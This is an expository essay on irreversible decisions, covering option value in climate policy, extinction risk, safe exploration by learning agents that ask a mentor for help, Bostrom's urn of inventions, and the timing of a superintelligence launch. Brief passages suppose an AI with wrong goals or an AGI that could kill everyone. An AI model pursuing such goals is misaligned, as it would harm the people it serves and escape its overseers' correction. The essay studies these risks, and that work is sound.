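Here r is the interest rate, α is the yearly trend in the harm per tonne, and σ measures how much that harm fluctuates. With an interest rate of 4% and no trend, the benefit must be 1.4 times the cost if σ is 10% a year, 2 times if it is 20%, and 3.7 times if it is 40%. A pollutant that lasts longer does more damage per tonne, so the benefit of cutting it reaches the required level sooner, but the multiple stays the same.

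Whether more uncertainty favours delay, however, depends on what is uncertain. In *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Saphores and Carr treat the amount of pollution as uncertain instead of the harm per tonne. They find no simple rule when this uncertainty is small, but when it is large enough, emissions should fall at once. In their model, harm rises more than in proportion to the amount of pollution, so large swings in the amount raise the average harm.

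### What learning implies for climate policy

Arrow, Fisher and Henry mostly considered all-or-nothing choices, but a society can choose how much carbon dioxide to emit. In 1980, the economist Larry Epstein gave a general condition for such choices. Let J(x, π) be the highest expected value people can achieve later if they choose x today and hold beliefs π after learning more. The slope of J with respect to x is the rate at which that later value changes as people choose more x today.

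Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) explain in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that people who expect better information should choose less x today if this slope is a concave function of π (one that curves downwards), and more x if it is convex. This is because better information pushes beliefs further towards one extreme or the other, and the wider spread lowers the average of a concave function. If x is emissions, a concave slope means that people who expect to learn more should emit less now.

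Many economists took the irreversibility effect to mean that the prospect of better information is a reason to cut emissions more now. But Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem can't be used to show they were right. In the working-paper version, they also adapted an existing numerical model of the climate and the economy, and found that for most settings, the prospect of better information about damage was a reason to cut emissions less now.

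Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) explain in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* that past emissions restrict later choices only if bad news would make people want to take more carbon out of the air than they put in. Otherwise, people can respond by cutting later emissions sharply. Gollier and colleagues thought people were unlikely to want net removal, which is less convincing now that many plans for meeting climate targets depend on removing carbon dioxide.

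Even without that restriction, the prospect of learning more lets people put off sacrifices until they know which ones are necessary, but putting them off leaves people exposed to a larger risk. In the model used by Gollier and colleagues, whether that prospect is a reason to cut emissions now depends on how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. It is a reason to cut if the dollar loses less than 1% of its value when people become 1% richer, and a reason to emit more if the dollar loses more than 1%, as many economic studies assume.

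Spending on precaution can also be irreversible. According to Pindyck, Charles Kolstad showed in 1992 that faster learning justifies lower emissions today if cutting them involves no unrecoverable spending, but can justify either lower or higher emissions if it does. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes this as a tension between emitting too much and investing in pollution control that turns out to be wasted. One way to ease this tension is to choose precautions that people can later drop. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996) suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one for this reason.

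These results concern how much the prospect of learning should change the best climate policy, and none of them shows that the policy should be weak. The best policy in a model can be steep emissions cuts, even if the prospect of better evidence makes them slightly less steep. The results date from the 1990s, and some of the learning expected then has since happened.

Narain and colleagues think critics have exaggerated how often the irreversibility effect fails. Some apparent failures depend on misjudging which choice is more flexible. For example, a firm might have to choose a factory's size before it knows how much it will sell. A small factory leaves more room to adjust if extra workers can easily make up for missing machines, but a large one does if they can't, so keeping options open doesn't always mean doing less.

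Narain and colleagues accept that the effect fails for some savers. When people strongly prefer steady consumption, the prospect of learning about future returns can lead them to save less today, although saving more would leave them more choices. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that the effect holds if information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. The valley example meets this condition, because the study is worth 3 to an owner who has waited and nothing to one who has already built the dam. Emissions may not meet it, because a society that has already emitted a great deal may have more use for knowing how dangerous warming is.

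### Surviving in order to decide later

Human extinction looks like the ideal case for keeping options open, because nobody would be left to reverse it. Bostrom argued in 2013 that people who are very unsure about their ultimate aims should value the ability to find out what matters and steer the future accordingly. MacAskill added in 2014 that if we survive, we can always let ourselves die out later or, more realistically, greatly reduce the population.

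*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from Rozendal's thesis *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future* (2019), sets out Bostrom's reasoning step by step. Leaving out an intermediate conclusion, it is:

1. We are profoundly uncertain about our ultimate aims.
2. If we are, there is great option value in preserving our ability to recognise what is valuable and to steer the future towards it.
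3. Preventing extinction preserves that ability.
4. Therefore, preventing extinction has great option value.

The argument is meant to persuade even people who doubt the future will be good. Suppose extinction is worth 0, and the future is equally likely to be worth 100 or −120. The average is −10, so if nobody could ever change course, survival would look slightly worse than extinction. But if people in a bad future would always recognise it and stop before much harm was done, the bad case would be worth about 0, and survival about 50 on average.

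More generally, if s is the chance that people in a bad future would stop it in time, survival is worth 60s − 10. Survival is better than extinction if s is more than one in six.

### Who would be able to stop?

Rozendal objects that a later generation would need both the ability and the motivation to change course. People with both would be powerful, well coordinated and concerned about everyone's welfare, so they would probably have created a good future in the first place. We should worry instead about futures in which someone has great power but lacks wisdom or concern for others, and in those futures nobody is likely to change course.

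In the example, s may be very low even if many possible futures contain wise and capable people. Suppose half of all futures contain such people, including 98% of the good futures but only 2% of the bad ones. Using the overall figure of 50% for s would put the value of the option at 30, but its true value is 1.2.

The forum post *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* collects several versions of this objection. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm in bad futures to come from indifferent or malicious agents, such as an AI with the wrong goals, which would make worse decisions than we would. Anthony DiGiovanni adds that if people settle distant stars before they have agreed on what matters, the distances could make it very hard to coordinate later.

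One commenter on the post points out that the option would belong to humanity, not to the person making the argument. Someone who expects future people to value harsh punishment, for example, has less reason to leave the decision to them. Rozendal notes that the option could be misused, since a small group might cause extinction even if the future looked overwhelmingly good.

Rozendal presents this as an objection to the second premise, but it seems to count more directly against the third. The ability to recognise value and steer towards it may well be precious. Survival is necessary for keeping that ability, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will have it.

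The forum post argues that some of the effort should go into making the future better if humanity survives. It says explicitly that it does not conclude we should consider increasing the risk of extinction.

### What is left of the argument

Lukas Gloor, whom the post quotes, accepts the objection but thinks that option value still raises the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit", for three reasons. Even a careful and well-meaning civilisation could make terrible mistakes, so the ability to change course would be of some use to it. Our descendants will also know more, and might discover that a future without humanity would contain more suffering than we now think. And if many people conclude after long thought that creating happy lives is very important, they will probably create more of them, so the future would be better by that standard than it looks today.

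Gloor doesn't think this consideration is enough to make preventing extinction the top priority for someone who gives only a small probability to the view that creating good lives matters as much as preventing suffering. The consideration matters more for someone who finds that view fairly plausible.

The objection is also strongest against the worst futures. It assumes that people in a bad world lack the ability or the will to improve it, but societies sometimes gain both. Britain profited from slavery for generations before Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish it in most of the empire. A future that is bad because people don't realize they are causing some harm might improve in the same way once they understand it. A future under a permanent tyranny probably wouldn't, so the value of the option depends on how likely each kind of bad future is.

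A reader of the forum post complained that its title made option value sound useless in general, when the post's objection applies only to preventing extinction. Preventing other kinds of lock-in can also keep options open, though the post's author replied that preventing lock-in isn't always good, since a bad arrangement might prevent a worse one. Forethought similarly argues that people can do a lot for the long-term future besides reducing existential risk. In the example, survival is worth −8.8 on average if people would stop 2% of bad futures in time. If better institutions raised that figure to 20%, survival would be worth 2, even if bad futures were just as likely to begin.

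## Learning by trial when some errors are final

The owner of the wild valley could wait for a study before deciding on the dam. When no study is coming, people usually find out what an action does by trying it. This works well in chess, where a program can lose a million games while it learns because every new game starts with all the pieces back on the board.

### Two unmarked doors

Most theory about learning by trial and error assumes that no mistake is final. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes several forms of this assumption. In some models, the learner's actions have no lasting effect on its surroundings. In others they can, but the learner can always undo the effects, or it starts over after each attempt. Researchers call an environment ergodic if the learner can get from any state to any other. The word has a different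 meaning in ergodicity economics.

Theorists have a good reason to assume that a learner can recover from any error, because without that assumption they can guarantee very little. Suppose a learner must choose between two unmarked doors. One leads to a room that yields 1 a day for ever and the other to a room that yields nothing, and neither room has a way out. If the learner goes left with probability p, the chance of ending up in the trap is 1 − p when the good room is on the left and p when it is on the right. At least one of these is 50% or more, so in at least one of the two cases the learner's expected loss over 1,000 days is at least 500, compared with someone who knew which door to take. If the rooms had exits, a learner who chose wrongly could switch after one day and lose only 1.

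Staying in the corridor doesn't help. If the corridor yields 0.5 a day, a learner who never opens a door avoids the trap but loses 500 in both worlds.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). Someone with a view about which door is more likely to be good can still act sensibly on it. But no learning method does well in both worlds, because the learner sees nothing before choosing that differs between them.

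### Curiosity and the cat

A theorist could ask for a weaker guarantee instead. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in the long run, it does as well as any agent could from the situation it has reached. An agent in the trap meets this standard because no agent could do better from there.

Even this is dangerous to ask for. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents that are certain to become optimal in this sense in every computable environment, that is, one whose probabilities a computer could calculate to any desired precision. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step. The paper's theorem makes one assumption about the agent's actual environment, called "No Heaven", which is that the agent's prospects never approach the maximum reward and stay there. Under this assumption, any given event is certain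 either to happen or to become inaccessible. The agent will therefore be destroyed unless the means of destroying itself disappear.

Suppose a robot in a room with a red button presses it three times and then never again. A second world is exactly like the first, except that a fourth press would bring the maximum reward forever. Everything the robot has seen fits both worlds. In the second world it never becomes optimal, because it never makes the press that would bring the maximum reward. An agent that is certain to become optimal in every world therefore can't stop at three presses, or at any other number. The same argument covers any computable plan, of any length, in any recognisable situation that keeps coming up. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma.

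For the second step, suppose that a plan has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it. The agent's chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

The assumption is needed because an agent that already gets nearly the maximum has nothing to gain from the button. But Cohen and colleagues report that all existing asymptotically optimal agents try everything whether or not the assumption holds.

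The theorem allows a second outcome, in which destruction becomes inaccessible to the agent. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated", reasoning that anything capable in the real world can destroy itself. Even a pen is enough, which is why mental hospitals worry about them. The word seems too strong for some cases, since an agent would lose very little if someone else had fenced off every cliff. But an agent can't count on that, and nothing in the theorem makes such a harmless outcome likely.

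The theorem also sets no schedule for exploration, so an asymptotically optimal agent could press the button once in a thousand years. Its practical lesson is mainly about what to require of a learner, because one that doesn't have to be asymptotically optimal can stop exploring. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and accepted that he might be missing something wonderful.

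An agent that maximises expected reward, given its beliefs, may make the same choice. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one lever always pays 0.5. The other either never pays or starts paying 1 at some unknown step and continues from then on. The agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the second lever will never pay and a 25% chance that it already pays. With a discount factor of 0.9, and values scaled so that a steady reward of 1 is worth 1, trying the second lever once at the start is worth 0.59, against 0.5 for ignoring it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever pay falls to about 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries the lever again, even if it starts paying at step 1,000.

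### Asking for help

Another approach is to let someone who knows the dangers do the exploring. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent called Mentee, which sometimes hands control to a mentor. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from watching. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often.

Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 squares, each with a one in five chance of hiding a trap that deducted 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps and scored higher on average than the mentor, which wasn't trying to collect rewards. It also beat three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. However, Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and Mentee could still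 enter a trap by misjudging a move when acting alone.

Plaut and his co-authors give a more explicit rule for when to ask. They measure success by regret, which is the mentor's expected total reward minus the learner's when both start from the same place. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than time, so that the average loss per day shrinks towards zero. For example, if regret grows with the square root of time, it is 100 after 10,000 days, an average of 0.01 a day, and 1,000 after a million days, an average of 0.001 a day.

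Sublinear regret is a good target when mistakes are small, but a poor one for a surgeon's fatal errors, because their number could still grow without limit. For catastrophes, Plaut and colleagues therefore want the learner's total risk beyond the mentor's to shrink towards zero as the planned task gets longer. This is possible even though risk adds up over time, because a learner that expects a longer task can be stricter from the first day about what it treats as familiar.

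In each new situation, the learner gets a suggested action from a default method that would work well if catastrophes were impossible. It takes that action if the mentor chose the same one in a similar past situation, meaning one within a distance ε. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also asks at random now and then to improve the default method.

The method depends on an assumption called local generalization: what was safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If a doctor has said that a 3 mm spot on an X-ray can be left alone, it is probably all right to leave a 3.1 mm spot. More precisely, using the mentor's action from a situation at distance d adds at most L × d to the risk, where L is a fixed number. The total extra risk is then at most

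(number of times the default is wrong) × L × ε

If the default is wrong 50 times and L × ε is 0.1%, the extra risk over the whole task is at most 5%. The learner can make many mistakes because it acts alone only where they are nearly harmless.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell also prove that if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, a learner that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. A mentor is therefore sufficient only if the mentor follows a rule simple enough to learn in a world without catastrophes.

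### From avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards

According to the 2025 paper, any learner guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in this setting will also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor. This is surprising, since someone who never leaves the house avoids most accidents but doesn't achieve much.

This is because nobody tells the learner what counts as a catastrophe. It sees only situations and the mentor's answers, so its guarantee has to hold for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. One such definition counts drifting away from the places the mentor would have reached as a catastrophe. Under that definition, a learner that stays at home fails if the mentor would have gone out to work.

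The proof splits the learner's regret into two parts. One part comes from being in worse situations than the mentor would be in, and the other from acting worse than the mentor would in the same situation. If R is the bound on total extra risk over T steps, the first part is at most T × R and the second at most R, so

regret ≤ (T + 1) × R

In the simplest case, where a single number describes each situation, R shrinks roughly like T^(−1/4), where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constants and slower-growing factors, a task of 10,000 steps has an R of 10% and a total regret of about 1,000, or 0.1 per step. For 100 million steps, R is 1% and the total regret is about a million, or 0.01 per step. The regret is therefore sublinear, meaning that the total grows more slowly than the number of steps.

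Plaut and colleagues say the method isn't ready for use. The learner must measure how similar two situations are, which nobody knows how to do reliably. The learner also needs far too much help when situations are complicated. By the same rough calculation, the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to 1% after 100 million steps if one number describes a situation, but only after 10^44 steps if it takes ten. Starting with a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the help it needs.

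### A civilisation with nobody to ask

Choosing between the two doors is easy with a mentor who already knows what is behind them. A young doctor can ask an older one because earlier patients died and somebody recorded why. Humanity has no older civilisation to ask about extinction, so anything that replaces the mentor has to supply knowledge that doesn't come from a previous fatal mistake.

Cohen and colleagues compare the mentor in their work to a parent, who tries for years to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. A civilisation can similarly try new things in a laboratory or in one region, where the damage would be limited and other people could learn from it. This doesn't work for dangers that appear only at full scale, or for a disease that could escape from the laboratory.

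People may also learn from mishaps that fall short of disaster. Plaut and colleagues mention that someone who has had serious food poisoning may take more care with food, though their model doesn't cover this kind of learning. Such learning helps only if the mild accident has the same cause as the fatal one would.

The third substitute is calculation. Physicists couldn't safely test whether the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, so they calculated that it wouldn't, and they were right. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom contrasts this with the Castle Bravo test of 1954. Scientists had predicted a yield of 6 megatons, and 8 at most, but the bomb yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom says it was lucky that the mistake was in this calculation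 rather than the one about the atmosphere.

When a calculated risk is very small, most of the real risk may come from the chance that the calculation is wrong. Suppose physicists put the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their work is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of disaster if it is. The real risk is then about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times their estimate. Checking the work again would do more good than refining the estimate.

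### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball if they had been easy to make, say from glass, metal and a battery. Nobody knew in advance that building one would take several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium.

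Bostrom hypothesizes that the urn contains at least one black ball, which is likely to devastate civilization unless the world first develops far stronger policing and global government. He leaves open whether this is true. His definition of devastation also includes events milder than an irreversible catastrophe, such as the death of 15% of the world's population or a halving of world output for more than a decade. Humanity might well recover from either, but it would then face the same danger again.

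Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, replaces the urn with a robot searching dangerous ground for rewards. At each step, the robot can explore somewhere new or return to places where it already knows there are rewards. This is a standard problem in machine learning, except that here the robot may fall into a trap or be destroyed. If it is too cautious, it never finds the best rewards, and if it takes too many risks, it is eventually destroyed. Manheim points out that either mistake could lose most of the value humanity might have had. Bostrom makes the same point about excessive caution when he says that giving up all new technology would amount to permanent stagnation, one of his four classes of existential catastrophe.

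A hypothetical example shows how much the best number of draws depends on the danger. Suppose the future is worth 10 if people stop inventing now, each white ball adds 1, and a black ball reduces the total to 0. The table gives the expected value of stopping after a fixed number of draws.

| Draws before stopping | Chance of a black ball per draw: 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
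| 90 | 91 | 40 | under 0.1 |
| 990 | 371 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |

The best number of draws is about 990 in the first column, 90 in the second and none in the third. The formula for a single gamble implies that another draw is worth the risk only if the chance of a black ball is below 1/(V + 1), where V is the value of the future before that draw. Each white ball raises V and so lowers this limit.

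Nobody knows which column we are in, and a long run of white balls, like humanity's long survival, is something only survivors can observe.

Bostrom suggests a more realistic version of the original picture, in which a ball's texture gives a clue to its colour. Suppose 1% of balls are black, but 90% of the black ones are among the roughest 10% of all balls. Drawing only from the smoother balls cuts the risk per draw to about 0.11%. The best plan is then to draw about 890 balls, with an expected value of about 335 instead of 40, provided the smoother balls are just as useful and there are enough of them. In practice, this means putting off the research that looks most dangerous and speeding up protective research. Bostrom's examples of what to avoid include biological weapons and cheaper ways to enrich uranium.

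Clues to a danger are useful only if people act on them, which is harder when many groups are developing new technologies. Bostrom imagines that calculations in the 1940s had shown a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that settling the question would have taken another ten years. The leaders of the American project would have wanted to wait, but they might still have gone ahead for fear that Germany would build a bomb first.

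Manheim adds that disaster doesn't require a black ball. The robot may weaken the ground as it digs, until one more step brings down the mine. Modern farms, for instance, rely on satellites, computer chips and remote servers as well as on soil and rain. If a system has no backups and needs all its parts, the small risks of each part failing add up, much as the risks of repeated gambles do. A long record of safe inventions therefore doesn't make the next one safe. Any rule that allows familiar actions without asking has a similar problem, since a familiar action can become dangerous as its surroundings become more fragile.

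### When news itself causes the collapse

In all these cases, better information about the danger would help or, at worst, make no difference. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (Kirk, 2026) describes an exception in which more precise information makes an irreversible collapse more likely, because people's beliefs can trigger the collapse.

A bank run is the simplest example. Suppose depositors think there is an 80% chance that their bank is sound, and will all withdraw their money if their estimate falls below 70%. The bank stays open unless there is a run, which closes it for good whether or not it was sound. Now suppose an inspector publishes the result of a test.

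| How often the test is right | Chance of a bad result | Belief that the bank is sound after a bad result | Chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 80% | 0% |
| 60% | 44% | 73% | 0% |
| 80% | 32% | 50% | 32% |
| 100% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

The 60% test is too weak to start a run. The 80% test is good enough to start one, and half the banks that close as a result are sound. On average, the news doesn't change what depositors believe, because good results balance bad ones. But a bad result can destroy the bank, while a good result can't make it any safer than it was when nobody was running. Kirk concludes that people who understood this might rationally choose vaguer information.

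In this example, the perfect test closes fewer banks than the 80% test because it never frightens people away from a sound one. This contradicts Kirk's further claim that full transparency gives the lowest chance of survival. The argument does show that news can't make survival more likely than silence if beliefs start on the safe side of the trigger. News can help when they start on the other side. Depositors who think there is only a 50% chance that the bank is sound will run if they hear nothing, but the 80% test has an even chance of giving a good result, which would raise their belief to 80% and save the bank.

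The result also holds only if people switch abruptly from one action to another and that action itself causes the collapse. They must all rely on the same public information, settled in advance, and have no way to investigate privately. A bank that suddenly stopped publishing its accounts would probably alarm its depositors more than the accounts would have. The result concerns only survival, although closing an insolvent bank early may save its creditors a good deal of money.

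These conditions exclude many of the catastrophes people worry about most. An asteroid's path doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it, so a better telescope can't make an impact more likely in this way. Nuclear war is a closer match, since a government that believes missiles are coming may launch its own. But if the existing warning system gives false alarms, a more accurate one could make war less likely, just as the perfect test closes fewer banks than the 80% one.

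Even where beliefs do trigger the collapse, removing the trigger may be better than hiding the news. If the government insures deposits, people have little reason to rush to withdraw their money after a bad result, and the inspector can still find out which banks are failing.

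## When staying put is also dangerous

Most of the choices so far included a safe option, such as leaving the valley wild or keeping away from the edge, but a patient with a failing heart has none. The heart may stop any week without an operation, and the patient may die during surgery.

The heart disease is a state risk, which accumulates for as long as someone stays in a situation. The operation is a transition risk, which someone takes once to leave that situation. Waiting always adds to the state risk, but it can reduce the transition risk if surgeons are getting better.

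"Do nothing irreversible" is not a safe rule. A civilisation that stays put while facing a 1% chance of destruction each year will probably not last a century. Even if staying put were safe, doing so for ever could amount to permanent stagnation, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe.

### The great downside dilemma

*The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) considers whether to take risks that would greatly improve the human condition if they succeeded but could end civilisation if they failed. Baum compares this to deciding whether to play Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone who is broke and sick with a disease they can't afford to treat might play. Chen's agents gamble near ruin for a similar reason.

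One of Baum's examples is the radio message astronomers sent from Arecibo in 1974 towards stars 25,000 light years away. Aliens might help us or destroy us, and no reply can arrive for about 50,000 years, so nobody knows yet whether sending it was safe.

Another example is reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth, which would replace one state risk with another because the Earth could warm rapidly if the programme were interrupted. Particles in the stratosphere drop out within about five to ten years, so if a war or a pandemic stopped the supply, this warming would add a second disaster to the first. Baum cites an estimate that the chance of nuclear war is between 0.1% and 1% a year, which comes to between 18% and 87% over two centuries.

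Baum suggests that if civilisation could survive ordinary warming but not a sudden halt to artificial cooling, it may be best not to start the cooling, however painful the warming and however unlikely the halt. Disregarding the likelihood of a halt goes too far, because unless the loss is infinite, some chance of a halt is small enough to accept.

Baum also asks whether to launch an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that has a 50% chance of killing everyone, if humanity otherwise has a 60% chance of dying out from something else. If the AGI would remove all the other dangers, launching it raises the chance of survival from 40% to 50%. This comparison assumes the AGI must be launched now or never. If the 60% risk is spread evenly over a century, the risk is about 0.9% a year, and waiting a year is better if it lowers the AGI's chance of killing everyone by more than about half a percentage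 point.

Baum points out that people can also make a gamble on AGI less tempting by cutting emissions and reducing poverty, which would leave humanity less desperate.

### How long to wait

In one example, each year of waiting yields 1 and carries a 1% chance of an irreversible catastrophe, which is worth 0. A successful transition ends the danger and is worth 1,000. Waiting forever is worth only 100, because it yields 1 a year for an average of 100 years. Attempting a transition with a 50% chance of failure is worth 500, which is far better than waiting forever, but attempting it later might be better still.

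If another year of preparation would cut the risk of the transition from 50% to 49%, waiting that year is worth

1 + 0.99 × 0.51 × 1,000 = 505.9

which is more than the 500 from going now. If it would cut the risk from 20% to 19.5%, waiting is worth

1 + 0.99 × 0.805 × 1,000 = 797.95

which is slightly less than the 800 from going now.

The yearly hazard destroys 1% of the transition's value, so waiting loses more when the transition is safer and therefore worth more. Another year of waiting is worthwhile only if it cuts the transition's risk by at least 0.40 percentage points when that risk is 50%, or 0.71 points when it is 20%.

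Looking only one year ahead can mislead. If research would achieve nothing for four years and then cut the risk from 20% to 5% in the fifth, waiting one year would be a mistake, but waiting five would be worth about 908. Looking one year ahead is enough when progress is steady. In the table, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 2% of its current value each year.

| Yearly hazard while waiting | Go when the transition's risk is down to | Years of waiting |
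|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 4.6% | 119 |
| 1% | 30% | 25 |
| 5% | 71% | 0 |

With the 1% hazard, the 25-year plan is worth about 565, although there is a 22% chance of falling into the hole before the transition begins.

### Superintelligence as surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics have, because 170,000 people already die every day and superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. The paper takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people now alive.

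The simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence works, it cuts everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

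which is true for any x below about 97%. The earlier formula for a single gamble gives the same limit, with 40 years at stake and 1,360 to gain. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets safety research lower the risk over time. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, the best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) ln [ p₀ (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

or immediately, if this is negative. Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and m₁ is the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. The table shows the wait in years that this formula gives.

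| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Long waits are best only when the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If research is very fast, the work is soon done, and if it is very slow, people die during the wait for little gain in safety. Even after the best wait, the risk can still be high. In the model, if it starts at 80% and progress is 1% a year, the best time to launch is when it has fallen only to 69%.

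### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the paper's later models, caring less about distant years favours a later launch because the extra centuries of life count for less, but it can favour an earlier one if life after the launch would be much better. Valuing the first extra decades of life more than the thousandth year also favours waiting somewhat longer. Bostrom finds that the general pattern holds in both cases.

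A larger change comes from separating the time spent developing AGI from a deliberate pause before deploying it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help. That burst might last weeks or months, followed by perhaps a year of fairly fast progress and then a slowdown. In most of the scenarios, the best plan includes a pause of months or a few years once AGI exists. In some, it is also best to speed up development to reach the productive period sooner.

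Another model adds safety tests. The decision-maker initially thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. A system fails a test with a probability equal to its risk. At the very start, passing a test would lower the average estimate to about 20%, and failing would raise it to about 80%. The best plan is then a rule for responding to results instead of a fixed date. As with the study of the wild valley, the tests are useful only if the people in charge will act on them.

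The best launch date also depends on how long a person has left to live. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of zero for someone with 8 years left and about 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst off favours launching sooner, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose.

A medical breakthrough would strengthen the case for waiting. If ordinary medicine cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would do less harm than waiting 10 years does now.

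Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could push research into secret or military programmes, or let computing power build up so that progress is explosive once the pause ends. It could also become permanent. If the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer a few more decades of waiting, each generation may postpone the launch again. A pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead is less likely to last too long, because it ends when a competitor catches up.

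### Objections to the surgery comparison

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's recommendations reckless. He objects that they leave out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work, and most of what living people want besides long and pleasant lives. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

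Häggström also wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent. The comparison with surgery makes this omission hard to excuse, because surgeons normally need the patient's consent even though an operation risks only that patient's life.

Bostrom says in the paper that the analysis explores one perspective and supports no particular policy. Häggström calls such a disclaimer "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom publish a case for haste without having to defend it. When readers raised similar complaints online, Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible overall view, and that philosophers often work out the implications of one view at a time. That is a fair defence of the method, but readers are more likely to remember the slogan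 about harbours than the assumptions behind it.

Some of these readers argued that the assumptions determine the answer in advance. If only living people matter, and only superintelligence can give them centuries of life, then a huge gamble is almost automatically worth taking. Bostrom answered that voters and governments already give little weight to people in the distant future, but that is very different from not caring whether anyone will exist then.

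One reader assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, to test how much this modest concern would change the results. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the original model recommends launching after about 9 years, when the risk is 32%. Giving up 10% of life expectancy allows a wait of about 22 years, which cuts the risk to 16%.

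The same reader pointed out that the simplest model gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and a certainty that 97% of people die while the rest live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second outcome monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the model shows only the effect on life expectancy, not that such a risk is acceptable, and that killing people in a lottery might be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not.

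The models also treat death as the worst outcome. Several readers feared that AI could instead leave many people in servitude with no escape. If failure were as bad as success is good, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97% to 49%.

Others asked why the paper has so little about different ways to live longer, such as anti-ageing medicine or freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would be a reason to wait longer, but thought that medical progress had been slow and that few people were willing to be frozen.

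### If future people count

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that every year of delay in settling space is an enormous loss, because so many happy lives are never lived. Yet it concludes that utilitarians should try to maximise the chance that settlement eventually happens, rather than its speed.

Delay loses only a tiny fraction of a very long future. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a one-year delay would reduce its value by a billionth, while one percentage point of extinction risk would reduce it by a hundredth. Removing that percentage point would be worth a delay of up to 10 million years. People alive today can't wait that long, and in the 2026 model a one-year delay leads to the deaths of 2.5% of them.

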